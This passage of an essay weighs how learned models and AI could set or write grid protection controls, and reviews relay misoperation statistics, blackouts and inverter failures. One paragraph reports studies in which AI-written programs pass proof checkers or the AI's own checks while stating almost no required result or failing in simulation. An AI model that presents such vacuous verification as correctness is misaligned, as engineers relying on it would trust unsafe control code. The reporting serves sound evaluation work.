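But the bound applies only to demands like those in the test. If the simulator leaves out some real behaviour of inverters or instruments, none of the 30,000 tests will include it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that a pass rate on sampled tests would be a good estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure, but that this is not true of learned models. Their errors can cluster in a region the sample barely covered.

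Real demands are not independent either. One storm can cause dozens of faults on neighbouring lines within hours, all with the same weather and the same equipment out of service. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in the software rises at first as clean demands accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a long clean run could mean that conditions stayed easy. They also found that recording failures without noting whether the software missed a danger or acted needlessly can make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

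A learned controller's clean record could lose value when the grid changes, such as when a line is added or a power station closes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a similar problem for self-driving cars that move to new conditions. In its example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, but 1,000 clean cases from before the change replace only about 120 new ones. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so it gives no credit for a record earned before retraining.

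### Confidence for the next few years only

A better reply is to require only enough evidence for a short period of limited use at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may fly tens of millions of times after perhaps 1,000 test flights. Regulators cannot have enough evidence in advance to cover all those flights, but they can have enough to cover a small fleet for six months. Safe operation during that period is then evidence for the next six months.

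*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much future operation a clean record can justify. The method starts from the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous design fault, and assumes the worst about everything else. With 92 per cent prior confidence, a clean record supports 95 per cent confidence of no failure over a future period five times as long. For a scheme with five demands a year, one clean year would justify about five more. With only 50 per cent prior confidence, it would take five clean years to justify one more.

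This is a weaker promise than the strict target. A 5 per cent chance of failure over 25 demands is about 1 in 500 per demand, which might be acceptable for a controller that trims voltages but not for one that disconnects cities. If a utility installs the controller at new sites at a steady rate, a failure-free first year supports only about another year and a half of operation, because many more units will be running.

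The result depends heavily on the prior confidence, which the equivalents for the four criteria have to justify. Bishop and colleagues think substantial confidence that a system has no faults is realistic for systems with limited tasks in protected surroundings, such as driverless metro trains, but not for cars on public roads. A neural network that moves one transformer tap within proven limits is closer to the train, while one that detects every kind of fault on a long line is closer to the car.

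Even a mathematical proof leaves some doubt. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a proof that a system fails no more than once in 10 million missions. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the proof is wrong, and a wrong proof would mean one failure in 100 missions, the estimated failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Operation without failures under close monitoring can lower that estimate, provided nobody retrains the model in the meantime.

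## The case for learned models that set conventional controls

Engineers could avoid much of this burden of proof if the learned model never acted on the grid. In the third position, learning produces the settings, rules or code for an ordinary control that engineers can read, and only that control acts on the grid. A distance relay with a learned reach works like any other distance relay, so an engineer who knows the reach can say in advance what the relay will do.

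This arrangement, unlike a purely advisory role, lets learned models take part in fast protection, because a setting may stay in force for hours or months, long enough for someone to review it. If the learned model fails, the control can keep its last approved settings. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists what a new tool needs before control-room staff will accept it, including a way to take manual control when it malfunctions. Here an operator could do that by restoring the standard settings.

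Engineers could also use the help, since wrong settings are already among the main causes of misoperations.

### Tuning a remedial action scheme

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built the Transformative Remedial Action Scheme Tool (TRAST), software that works out such settings. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* (Fan, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes its trial on the remedial action scheme at Jim Bridger, a coal-fired power station in Wyoming. When a fault threatens the lines that carry the station's power west, the scheme trips some of its generating units to keep the grid stable. The westward path can carry 2,400 MW with the scheme in service, but the station has to cut its output to 1,300 MW without it.

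The scheme decides when to act by comparing conditions with arming levels, which it calculates from measurements and a set of coefficients. A simplified version, with invented numbers, might be:

arming level = 2,000 − 0.4 × F

F is the flow on a neighbouring path, in megawatts. If F is 500, the scheme arms once the station's lines carry 1,800 MW. An engineer can see at a glance that every extra 100 MW on the neighbouring path lowers the arming level by 40 MW.

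The real scheme is much harder to tune. It uses different coefficients depending on which lines and equipment are in service, and its design covers more than 600 such states and 38 possible failures, or over 22,000 combinations. Engineers chose the coefficients cautiously, through experience and manual tuning, so the scheme sometimes trips generators unnecessarily. Fan and colleagues estimate that improving it could be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year.

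TRAST derives the coefficients from simulations:

1. It reduces a year of measurements, 17,520 readings of seven quantities, to 365 representative operating points.
2. It generates thousands of variations on a planning model of the western grid and looks for ones that match those points. For Jim Bridger it generated 11,670 and found 295 matches.
3. From each match it raises the flow on the main path in steps of 20 MW and simulates failures, to find the limit beyond which voltage no longer recovers as WECC requires.
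4. It fits a formula that predicts the limit from measurements such as line flows and voltages.

In step 3, only 116 of the 295 starting points would run in the simulator, partly because the planning models described some equipment inaccurately or were out of date. That left 116 examples for 100 candidate inputs, so a formula could easily fit the examples without capturing a real relationship. Ranking the inputs by importance helped shorten the list, but the remaining inputs still overlapped heavily.

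With so little data, ordinary linear regression outperformed a neural network. Fan and colleagues expected both to improve with more examples. The regression's better performance was convenient for the third position because engineers can read a linear formula and the existing scheme can already run it.

There is little evidence that the new coefficients work. The team compared the formula's predictions with 12 randomly chosen simulated cases. Even if all 12 had counted as failure-free demands, the zero-failure test from the previous section would show only that the error rate was below about 22 per cent. The team kept validation in simulation because a live test would have required a second, standalone scheme, and it found no standard for validating one. Engineers from PacifiCorp, which owns the scheme, and from Idaho Power tried the prototype on a laboratory server in 2018. PNNL received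 a patent in June 2021, according to its *trast accomplishments*.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Learning can also produce the whole rule, for example as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. To make a security rule this way, engineers simulate thousands of operating conditions and label each one by whether the grid would survive a particular failure. A program then picks the questions that best separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. The tree might show, for instance, that losing a certain line is dangerous if it carries more than 1,800 MW and fewer than three generators are running at its far end. Operators or dispatch software can apply that rule alongside their existing limits.

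Cremer, Bellizio and colleagues studied machine learning for this kind of security assessment and for control. They argue that as renewable generation makes operation more volatile, grids without new decision tools will have to invest more in redundant equipment to stay as secure as they are now.

Policy distillation starts from a trained controller instead of labelled conditions. Engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, record what it does in many situations, and fit a simpler model to the recordings. They keep only the simpler model.

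Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tried this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller had to relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside substations, which reroutes power without cutting off customers. Their network had two layers of 256 neurons, with more than 65,000 weights between those two layers alone, and chose among 219 actions. They recorded its choices only when at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so quiet periods would not dominate the data.

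The distilled tree had 199 nodes, of which 99 were questions and 100 were endings that each specified an action. No decision took more than 18 questions. The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3 per cent of test situations and one of the network's top three in 99.9 per cent.

Such a large reduction might be expected to cost some performance, but the tree did better than the network it copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran each controller through 100 new episodes of up to three weeks:

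| Controller | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural network | 37 | 4,530 |
| Distilled tree | 59 | 5,584 |

The 23 per cent gain in reward probably reflects this network more than distillation in general. Training had stopped early, and the network still chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly. The tree always takes the same action in the same situation, so some of the improvement may come from removing that randomness. Distilling a fully trained network might not raise the reward at all, and could lower it. The task was also easy to compress, because two substation changes accounted for a large share of the network's choices.

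The tree was readable but still not safe. It failed to complete 41 of the 100 episodes, and in one that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. It mostly checks which equipment is connected where, whereas the network had relied mainly on how heavily lines were loaded. An engineer may find these checks easier to audit, but the same connections can occur with very different power flows, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do poorly in conditions it has not encountered. They regard it as a candidate that would still need hard limits on its actions and a conservative fallback, and they did not attempt formal verification.

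A decision tree with 100 endings still leaves engineers more than 100 cases to study. Each ending covers every grid condition that gives the same results on the tests leading to it, and the measurements the tree never tests can take any value. But engineers can see where each group of conditions begins and ends, which they could not do with the neural network, and they can focus their simulations on those boundaries.

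### Code with a proof attached

AI can also write conventional control software, along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The controller in service is then ordinary code, with no learned model running. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so engineers need not trust the AI.

Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It started from existing tests that feed a library many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that 239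 of these test programs would exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug.

For protection software, a proof like this would be useful but far from sufficient, because a relay program that never trips could satisfy it. Engineers would want a stronger specification, for example that the relay must trip at once whenever the measured impedance is below 8 ohms. A proof of that would cover every possible voltage and current, which no test programme can do.

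Even then, the proof would establish only that the code matches the formula. On the 10-ohm line with a second source at its midpoint, the proved program would misread the fault as the ordinary relay did, and would delay the trip as specified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the hard part still needs experts, but other evidence supports them.

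Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used a published method to have an earlier Claude model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separate specification, and almost 95 per cent stated no required result, so the checker had little to check. The method had not asked for such statements, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting acceptance as if it meant correctness. Their own system makes every program prove something about a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, which suggests that some specifications did not capture what the user wanted.

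An AI that writes both the code and the specification can make the same mistake in both. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machinery such as conveyors and grippers. One program, which was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiver, passed every check the AI had generated for it but got stuck in the simulated plant. Both the program and the checks required confirmation of receipt before the gripper let go, but the receiver could not confirm receipt until the gripper had let go. Across the benchmark, four systems that combined code generation with verification did not consistently beat a model that only wrote the code.

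Utilities have some protection against this error, because before anyone programs a relay or remedial action scheme, their engineers already write down what it must do. If the AI has to prove that its code does what that document requires, the proof should fail when the AI has misunderstood the requirements. Errors in the document itself would remain, as they do with human programmers.

### Settings that change every hour

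An arming formula, a distilled tree and a proved program are all deterministic, and engineers can limit all three to narrow tasks. They differ in how directly they are based on physics. Relay code can implement a formula derived from circuit laws. The Jim Bridger coefficients are a statistical fit to physical simulations, which is arguably no worse than the experience and manual tuning behind the old coefficients. The tree's rules come from whatever worked for a neural network in a simulator.

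Exhaustive study is harder to preserve. If a learned model proposed new arming coefficients once a year, engineers could review them like any others, but hourly changes would produce 8,760 versions a year. A sceptic can fairly object that the learned model would then determine whether the scheme acts. Raising a threshold at noon in effect prevents the scheme from acting at 12:05, and having a scheme that is easy to read does not help much. The western rule that sends changed logic back for review does not fit this case well, because reviewing every new set of coefficients would be impossible and exempting them would leave the learned model's changes unexamined.

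However, frequent retuning may not be necessary. The arming formula already adapts to the measured flows while its coefficients stay fixed, and engineers can study a fixed formula once, over the full range of flows.

Where settings do have to change, supporters of the third position reply that engineers can study the bounds once instead of each setting. As with the transformer tap, if the grid performs acceptably at every value between two limits, the learned model can choose any value within them and ordinary code can reject anything outside. This works well when the choice affects only cost or efficiency, such as how to divide routine adjustments among generators that could all do the job.

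A fixed bound works less well for arming levels. A level set too high leaves the scheme unarmed at a flow that is unsafe without it. If 1,800 MW is the highest level that is safe in all conditions, engineers could use it as a fixed setting without a learned model. A model confined below that level could only arm the scheme more often and cause more unnecessary trips. The savings come from raising the level to 2,000 MW when conditions are favourable, which the bound would prevent. Engineers would therefore need a separate bound for each set of conditions, perhaps for each of the 600 states at Jim Bridger, and the model could produce savings only from the variation within each state. Fan and colleagues did not estimate how large those savings would be.

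Settings can also interact. If each of 38 arming levels could be set to either end of its range, there would be about 275 billion combinations, so engineers would have to show that the levels do not affect one another or find a worst case that covers every combination. They would also have to limit how quickly the model changes settings, because a voltage regulator that is stable at either of two settings may still disturb its neighbours if the model keeps switching it between them.

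## How often relays and remedial action schemes act wrongly

The sceptical argument depends on engineers having understood legacy automation thoroughly before they trusted it. This can be checked against the automation's service record, because North American utilities must report when a protection system acts wrongly and give the cause. According to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), about one in 22 operations in the western interconnection in 2024 was a misoperation, and human error accounted for more than half of the misoperations.

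### How the rate is computed

NERC defines a misoperation as a composite protection system's failure to operate as intended. "Composite" means all the equipment that protects one line, transformer or other element, taken together. If one relay fails but its duplicate clears the fault on time, nobody reports a misoperation, so individual devices fail more often than the published rates suggest. The rate is a simple fraction:

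misoperation rate = misoperations / protection system operations

Western utilities reported 214 misoperations in 2024. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 4,698 operations for the region, which gives 4.55 per cent.

That was the lowest western rate in five years, even though misoperations rose from 196 in 2023 to 213 in 2024 by NERC's count, which differs from WECC's by one. The rate fell because operations rose faster, from 4,138 to 4,698. Lightning and falling branches cause faults, and most faults lead to correct operations, so a stormy year can lower the rate even if no relay has improved. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, finds higher rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when there are fewer operations.

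Rates for 2024, worked out from NERC's counts, varied almost threefold between regions:

| Region | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Midwest and Great Plains | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| West | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Southeast | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| Texas | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
| All regions | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

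In the Northeast, misoperations increased while operations fell. NERC attributes part of the increase to flooding, repeat misoperations on equipment that owners had not yet fixed, and a change in one company's reporting.

More recent figures show no common trend. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) gives 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the fourth quarter of 2025, or 4.3 per cent. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the rate in Texas rose from 4.6 per cent in 2024 to 6.0 per cent in 2025, though NERC's counts give a slightly lower rate for 2024. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected little change for the Midwest and Great Plains after the region's lowest rate in six years. According to the American Public Power Association,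 NERC's June 2026 State of Reliability report found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 but warned that new risks are reducing the margin for error.

### Needless trips and failures to trip

Engineers define a relay's dependability as the certainty that it will trip for every fault it is meant to clear, and its security as the certainty that it will not trip otherwise. There is a trade-off between the two. For example, setting a distance relay to a longer reach makes it more dependable but less secure.

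Of the 104 western misoperations in 2024 that came from wrong settings, logic or design, 95 were needless trips and nine were failures to trip or slow trips. WECC attributes the imbalance to a general practice of favouring dependability. If a relay fails to trip, current keeps flowing into the fault until relays farther away disconnect it. Until then, high current runs through expensive equipment that can take a long time to replace.

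A needless trip usually does less harm. If there is no fault, it removes one healthy element, a loss the N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand. But 70 of the 95 needless trips happened during a real fault elsewhere, so the grid lost a healthy element as well as the faulted one.

A single rate doesn't show these differences. The 4.3 per cent for late 2025 was a good result by WECC's standards, yet that quarter included six failures to trip or slow trips during faults, more than usual. In 2024 NERC introduced an impact score that runs from about 0.3 to 1 and depends on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. One misoperation in ReliabilityFirst's region that year scored 0.94. A generator failed to trip during a fault because workers had left an error in its protection.

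Misoperations are much more common in serious disturbances than in everyday operation. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that met its reporting criteria in 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. The misoperations did not necessarily start these events, since a disturbance also gives relays more chances to go wrong. But misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse, according to a passage quoted in *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study.

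### Why a misoperation rate is not a test error

A neural network that gets 99.9 per cent of its test cases right has not been shown to be 45 times better than the western misoperation rate of 4.55 per cent, because the two figures have different denominators. The network's error rate is a share of all test cases, including those where the right answer is to do nothing. The misoperation rate is a share of operations, which leaves out the far more numerous occasions when a relay correctly did nothing.

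Suppose a relay faces 1,000 disturbances, of which 20 are faults it should clear and 980 are faults on other lines or harmless events. It clears all 20 and trips needlessly once. That is one error in 1,000 disturbances, a test error of 0.1 per cent, but one error in 21 trips, a misoperation rate of 4.8 per cent. An ordinary relay with a misoperation rate close to the western average could therefore match the network's test score.

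The zero-failure test has the same problem. Passing it at 4.55 per cent of demands would not show that a learned relay was as good as western relays, because their 4.55 per cent is a share of operations.

Utilities' figures also include errors caused by reversed wiring, dead batteries and noisy communication links, which a test set made from clean simulations leaves out. In the west in 2024, 57 of the 214 misoperations came from measurement circuits, control power, communications or mistakes workers had left uncorrected. A learned model connected to the same wiring would get the same bad inputs. For a fair comparison, engineers could run a conventional relay and a learned one on the same line, record every disturbance, including those where neither should trip, and count false trips and missed trips separately.

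### What goes wrong

Incorrect settings caused 88 of the western misoperations in 2024, or 41 per cent. That was 60 per cent more than the 55 in 2023. Settings, logic and design errors together caused 104, up 48.6 per cent from 2023.

All 104 were on microprocessor relays, the small computers that have largely replaced electromechanical devices. WECC points out that these relays are now widely used and that nearly all new schemes and upgrades, where setting errors are most likely, involve them. The count therefore does not prove that the newer relays are worse. WECC suggests that engineers' unfamiliarity with configuring them and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed to the increase.

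The details suggest that engineers had not exhaustively studied everything they switched on. Some of the errors were in logic for detecting broken conductors, which is relatively new, and WECC says that misoperations are more likely when utilities adopt new relay technology. In other cases, relays tripped on inrush, the surge of current when a transformer is switched on. Engineers have long understood inrush, and relays have a setting to ignore it, but someone had set the threshold wrongly.

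Human error accounts for 57 per cent of western misoperations if the count includes mistakes that remain after workers finish a job and leave the site. According to NERC, the share across North America was 43 per cent in 2024.

Only 12 western misoperations, about 6 per cent, had no known cause. Six of them involved electromechanical relays, which are older and simpler but keep no record of events. An engineer may know how such a relay works and still be unable to say what it measured just before it tripped. Good records seem to help diagnosis as much as a simple mechanism does, though 12 cases are too few to be sure.

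The 6 per cent figure also overstates how much utilities know. In many of the 30 cases classed as relay failures, the owner replaced the relay without finding out why it had failed. Even if owners explained none of those 30, they still identified the cause in 172 of the 214 cases, or 80 per cent.

Texas has a weaker record. Texas RE reports that the share of misoperations there with no known cause rose to 17 per cent in 2025, and that owners had at least begun corrective action for only about 70 per cent of that year's misoperations.

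### Remedial action schemes

These rates cover protection systems, not remedial action schemes, which have their own standard. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, give a total of 552 schemes in North America. Of these, 282 were in the western region's database in April 2016. The north-eastern region had another 117. Most of the figures outside the west come from a 2013 report, so the total is approximate and old.

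PRC-012-2 requires owners to investigate every time a scheme acts and every time it fails to act when it should. They have to answer four questions:

1. Did the conditions on the grid properly trigger the scheme?
2. Did it respond as designed?
3. Did its action solve the problem it was there to solve?
4. Did the action have any unintended or harmful effect?

If the answers reveal a deficiency, the owner sends the analysis to the reliability coordinator, draws up a corrective action plan with a timetable, and carries out the plan. The standard sets no common deadline for finishing the repair. It also doesn't count some failures as incorrect operations, such as when one of two duplicate schemes fails but the other works.

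The nine requirements that Henneberg and Erwin describe do not include publishing a failure rate, and owners share an analysis with the coordinator only when it finds a problem. A count of wrong operations would be hard to interpret anyway, because many schemes rarely act.

The standard also limits the harm a scheme can do by mistake. Unless a scheme has limited impact, planners must check that the grid would still perform acceptably if one faulty component triggered the scheme when nothing was wrong. Designers can meet this requirement with voting, in which two of three devices must agree before the scheme acts.

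Regulators settled these rules long after the schemes had begun acting on their own. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had refused to enforce earlier standards for reviewing the schemes, calling those standards "fill in the blank" because they left the content to each region. As late as 2013, schemes were still getting their authority through each region's own review process, with no enforceable continental standard.

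### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the blackout to Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into trees while a failed alarm system left operators unaware of the problem. The power those lines had carried shifted to other lines. At 4.06 pm a distance relay tripped one of these, the Sammis–Star line, although the line had no fault.

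The relay had a third zone, a slow backup that reaches far beyond the end of the line in case other relays fail. On a heavily loaded grid, voltage sags as current rises, and both changes lower the impedance the relay calculates. With invented numbers, a line at 200,000 volts and 1,500 amps reads 133 ohms. If voltage falls to 180,000 and current rises to 2,400 amps, the reading drops to 75 ohms. A third zone set to 80 ohms would treat that as a distant fault and trip. (A real relay also takes account of the angle between voltage and current, which helps it tell load from a fault but did not help enough here.)

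The task force found that the local problem became a cascade when the Sammis–Star line was lost. Over the next few minutes, relays with similar settings disconnected other overloaded lines, each time pushing more power onto the rest. Favouring dependability makes sense for a single relay, but on a stressed grid it caused many relays to act wrongly in the same way at nearly the same time.

The error was easy to correct once engineers understood it. NERC told owners to check the third-zone settings on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The relays had to carry 150 per cent of the line's emergency current rating, at 85 per cent of normal voltage, without tripping. If the line in the example had an emergency rating of 2,000 amps, the test would use 3,000 amps and 170,000 volts, which is about 57 ohms. A relay set at 80 ohms would trip and fail the test. NERC later made a similar requirement mandatory.

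*Arizona–Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), by FERC and NERC staff, describes a blackout that involved automatic schemes rather than a relay's backup zone. After a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped, the power it had carried towards San Diego took other routes, including lines from the north that passed through the San Onofre nuclear plant. A remedial action scheme farther east then tripped generators and another line, which put still more power on the northern route.

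An automatic scheme at San Onofre cut San Diego off from the north when the current on that route exceeded 8,000 amps, as it was set to do. San Diego and northern Baja California did not have enough generation of their own and blacked out, and both San Onofre reactors shut down. In all, about 2.7 million customers lost power in the 11-minute disturbance.

The scheme had responded as designed, but the FERC and NERC staff found that none of the affected grid operators, including the scheme's owner, had studied how it would affect the wider grid. The scheme was deterministic and narrow, and anyone could read its trigger. It still had the authority to black out a city, even though it had not undergone the study that is supposed to justify such authority.

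### Correctability as a fifth criterion

Optimists take this record as evidence that the four criteria are an ideal that legacy automation never met. Utilities kept relays in service even though 4 to 12 per cent of their operations were wrong, and nobody proposed that an operator approve each trip. Requiring learned models to be nearly perfect, they argue, would hold them to a stricter standard than relays ever had to meet.

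That argument is sound, but it does not show how much error utilities would accept from a learned model. They tolerate relay errors partly because most are needless trips that affect one or two elements. A model that erred as often could be much more dangerous if more of its errors were failures to trip, or if identical copies failed together. Conventional relays can also fail together, as they did in 2003.

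Sceptics can argue instead that legacy automation earned trust because its mistakes could be found and corrected. After a misoperation, an engineer can usually identify a wrong setting or a reversed wire, fix it, and look for the same fault elsewhere. After 2003, NERC checked thousands of relays using one calculation. In ReliabilityFirst's region, misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and the organisation believes its quarterly peer reviews of them have helped.

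Correctability could therefore be a fifth criterion. It fits the record better than exhaustive study does, though also imperfectly. ReliabilityFirst warns that owners rushing to restore power often switch equipment back on before diagnosing the problem, and the relay then misoperates again. In 2003 and 2011, the correction came only after millions of people had lost power. The industry is also still improving how it learns from errors. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations for protection engineers by the end of 2026.

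A learned model could meet part of this criterion easily. If its weights are frozen and it logs its inputs, engineers can replay a mistake exactly, which they cannot do with an electromechanical relay that kept no record. Correcting the mistake is harder, because retraining can make previously correct responses wrong. The criterion therefore favours designs that engineers can correct without retraining, for example by tightening a limit on the model's output or changing one branch of a decision tree.

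It also gives some support to using learned models to choose settings. If a tool had prevented all 88 western misoperations caused by incorrect settings in 2024 without adding any of its own, the western rate would have been about 2.7 per cent. A real tool would not do that well, but its mistakes would be wrong relay settings, which engineers already know how to find and change.

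## Inverter software that was trusted before it was studied

Engineers sometimes get relay settings wrong, but they work them out before the relay goes into service. The people who run the transmission grid paid far less attention to the software in solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and looked closely at how it behaves during a fault only after it controlled a large share of some regions' power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the first major investigation, notes that large solar plants in California's main balancing area had by then reached a peak of 9,800 MW and met 47 per cent of demand on some days of light demand.

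### What the software does

An inverter converts direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, producing pulses that average out to a smooth wave. Software determines almost all of an inverter's response to a fault, whereas a conventional generator's first response depends largely on its spinning mass and windings.

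Most installed inverters are "grid-following": they track the grid's voltage wave and time their own current to match it. The usual tracking routine is a phase-locked loop (PLL), which keeps a running estimate of where the wave is in its cycle. A simplified version for a 60 Hz grid is:

estimated frequency = 60 + Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated e)

Here e is the angle, in degrees, by which the measured wave is ahead of the estimate, and engineers choose the constants Kp and Ki. When e is positive, the loop speeds up until the estimate catches up.

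The software also limits current, typically to little more than the inverter's rating, because too much can burn out the transistors in milliseconds. A conventional generator, by contrast, can briefly feed several times its rated current into a fault.

During a disturbance, the software controls whether the inverter keeps supplying current. NERC describes three modes. In continuous operation, the inverter injects current as usual. In momentary cessation, it stays connected but stops injecting active current until voltage returns to normal. When it trips, it stops injecting current and typically waits about five minutes before returning to service. Grid engineers want inverters to "ride through" a fault, which means staying connected and continuing to support the grid.

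Manufacturers keep this code secret so that rivals cannot copy it. Planners still have to simulate the plant, so they use substitutes. A generic model is a standard template with the plant's numbers filled in. Anyone can read it, but it may leave out the routine that would trip the plant. A sealed model is a compiled file from the manufacturer that takes in voltages and outputs currents but hides the calculation. It can be more accurate, but planners cannot see for themselves whether it matches the software and settings in the field.

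### Blue Cut, 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. The line's protection cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as designed. Solar output still fell by 1,178 MW, although the fault did not cut off any solar plant from the grid.

NERC attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that misread the frequency, which never actually fell below 59.867 Hz. A fault can make the voltage wave jump suddenly in phase. Suppose Kp is 0.2 Hz per degree and the wave jumps back by 20 degrees. The estimated frequency immediately drops by 4 Hz, to 56 Hz, although the region's generators are still turning at almost normal speed. The loop would correct the estimate within a few cycles, but these inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below, which is less than one cycle.

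The 57 Hz setting came from a misunderstanding of NERC's standard. A table in the standard listed "instantaneous trip" for that frequency in the western grid, and many manufacturers thought this meant inverters had to trip. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that plants may trip at that frequency if they need to protect equipment, but do not have to.

Momentary cessation accounted for another 450 MW or so. When voltage dipped below 90 per cent of normal, the inverters stopped injecting current and took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on excess current on the direct-current side, and the manufacturers had not found the cause when NERC published its report.

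Many manufacturers had also taken their default settings from IEEE 1547, a standard originally meant for generators under 10 MW on distribution lines. A generator that keeps running after the utility disconnects one of those lines can endanger repair crews, so prompt disconnection makes sense there, but on the transmission grid it removes power just when a fault has disturbed the system. The US electrical code required solar developers to buy inverters with a certification, UL 1741, that tested for the distribution behaviour. A developer could therefore comply with the code by installing equipment that conflicted with NERC's reliability standard.

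Once they knew what to look for, Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator identified 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017. The investigators' simulations suggested that a single fault could pull voltage below 90 per cent at inverters supplying about 7,200 MW. Another wildfire, in October 2017, led to the loss described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).

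### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

The problem also occurred in Texas on 9 May 2021. Protection cleared a fault near Odessa normally, but solar output fell by more than 1,100 MW, including at plants up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021). At some plants, the inverter's phase-locked loop lost synchronism with the grid voltage. Others tripped because voltage at the inverter rose too high.

In June 2022, a fault in the same area reduced solar output by 1,709 MW. ERCOT (2022) found that nine of the 14 solar sites affected had also lost output the year before. Output also fell by about 309 MW at a conventional gas-fired plant near the Rio Grande Valley when a turbine lost the current that magnetises its generator.

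The first round of repairs fell short at one solar farm, "Plant B" in ERCOT's update on the repairs (2022). The plant lost 150 MW in 2021 when its phase-locked loop lost synchronism, and technicians then disabled the function that had tripped it. In 2022 it lost 133 MW when a separate check, for sudden jumps in the phase of the voltage, tripped it. The check is meant to protect line workers on distribution networks. Neither the transmission grid nor the inverter needs it, but UL 1741 certification required it. The manufacturer recommended raising the check's threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or turning it off.

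Changing a number or disabling a check corrected each of these mistakes, but the grid operator could not make the change itself. Owners had to request it from the manufacturer, plant by plant, and fixing one check did not reveal which check would trip next.

WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four similar losses between March and June 2024, the largest of 1,046 MW. Protection cleared the initial fault correctly in all four.

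### Spain and Portugal, 2025

Inverters were also involved in the Iberian blackout, but secret code was a smaller factor. The main issue was reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to output. A plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 megavars of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, regardless of the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that such plants provided no dynamic voltage control, and that rapid changes in their output caused rapid changes in voltage.

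The plants were operating as instructed. The US electricity research institute EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had required voltage control capability for many years but had not used it. European solar associations quoted by pv Europe point out that renewable plants were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control at the time. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

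Conventional plants were supposed to control voltage, but their support was ineffective. Spanish rules required them to match a reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time, but did not specify how quickly they should respond to a change and set no financial penalty for missing the target. ENTSO-E found that some plants had not met the requirement, although some may have had exemptions.

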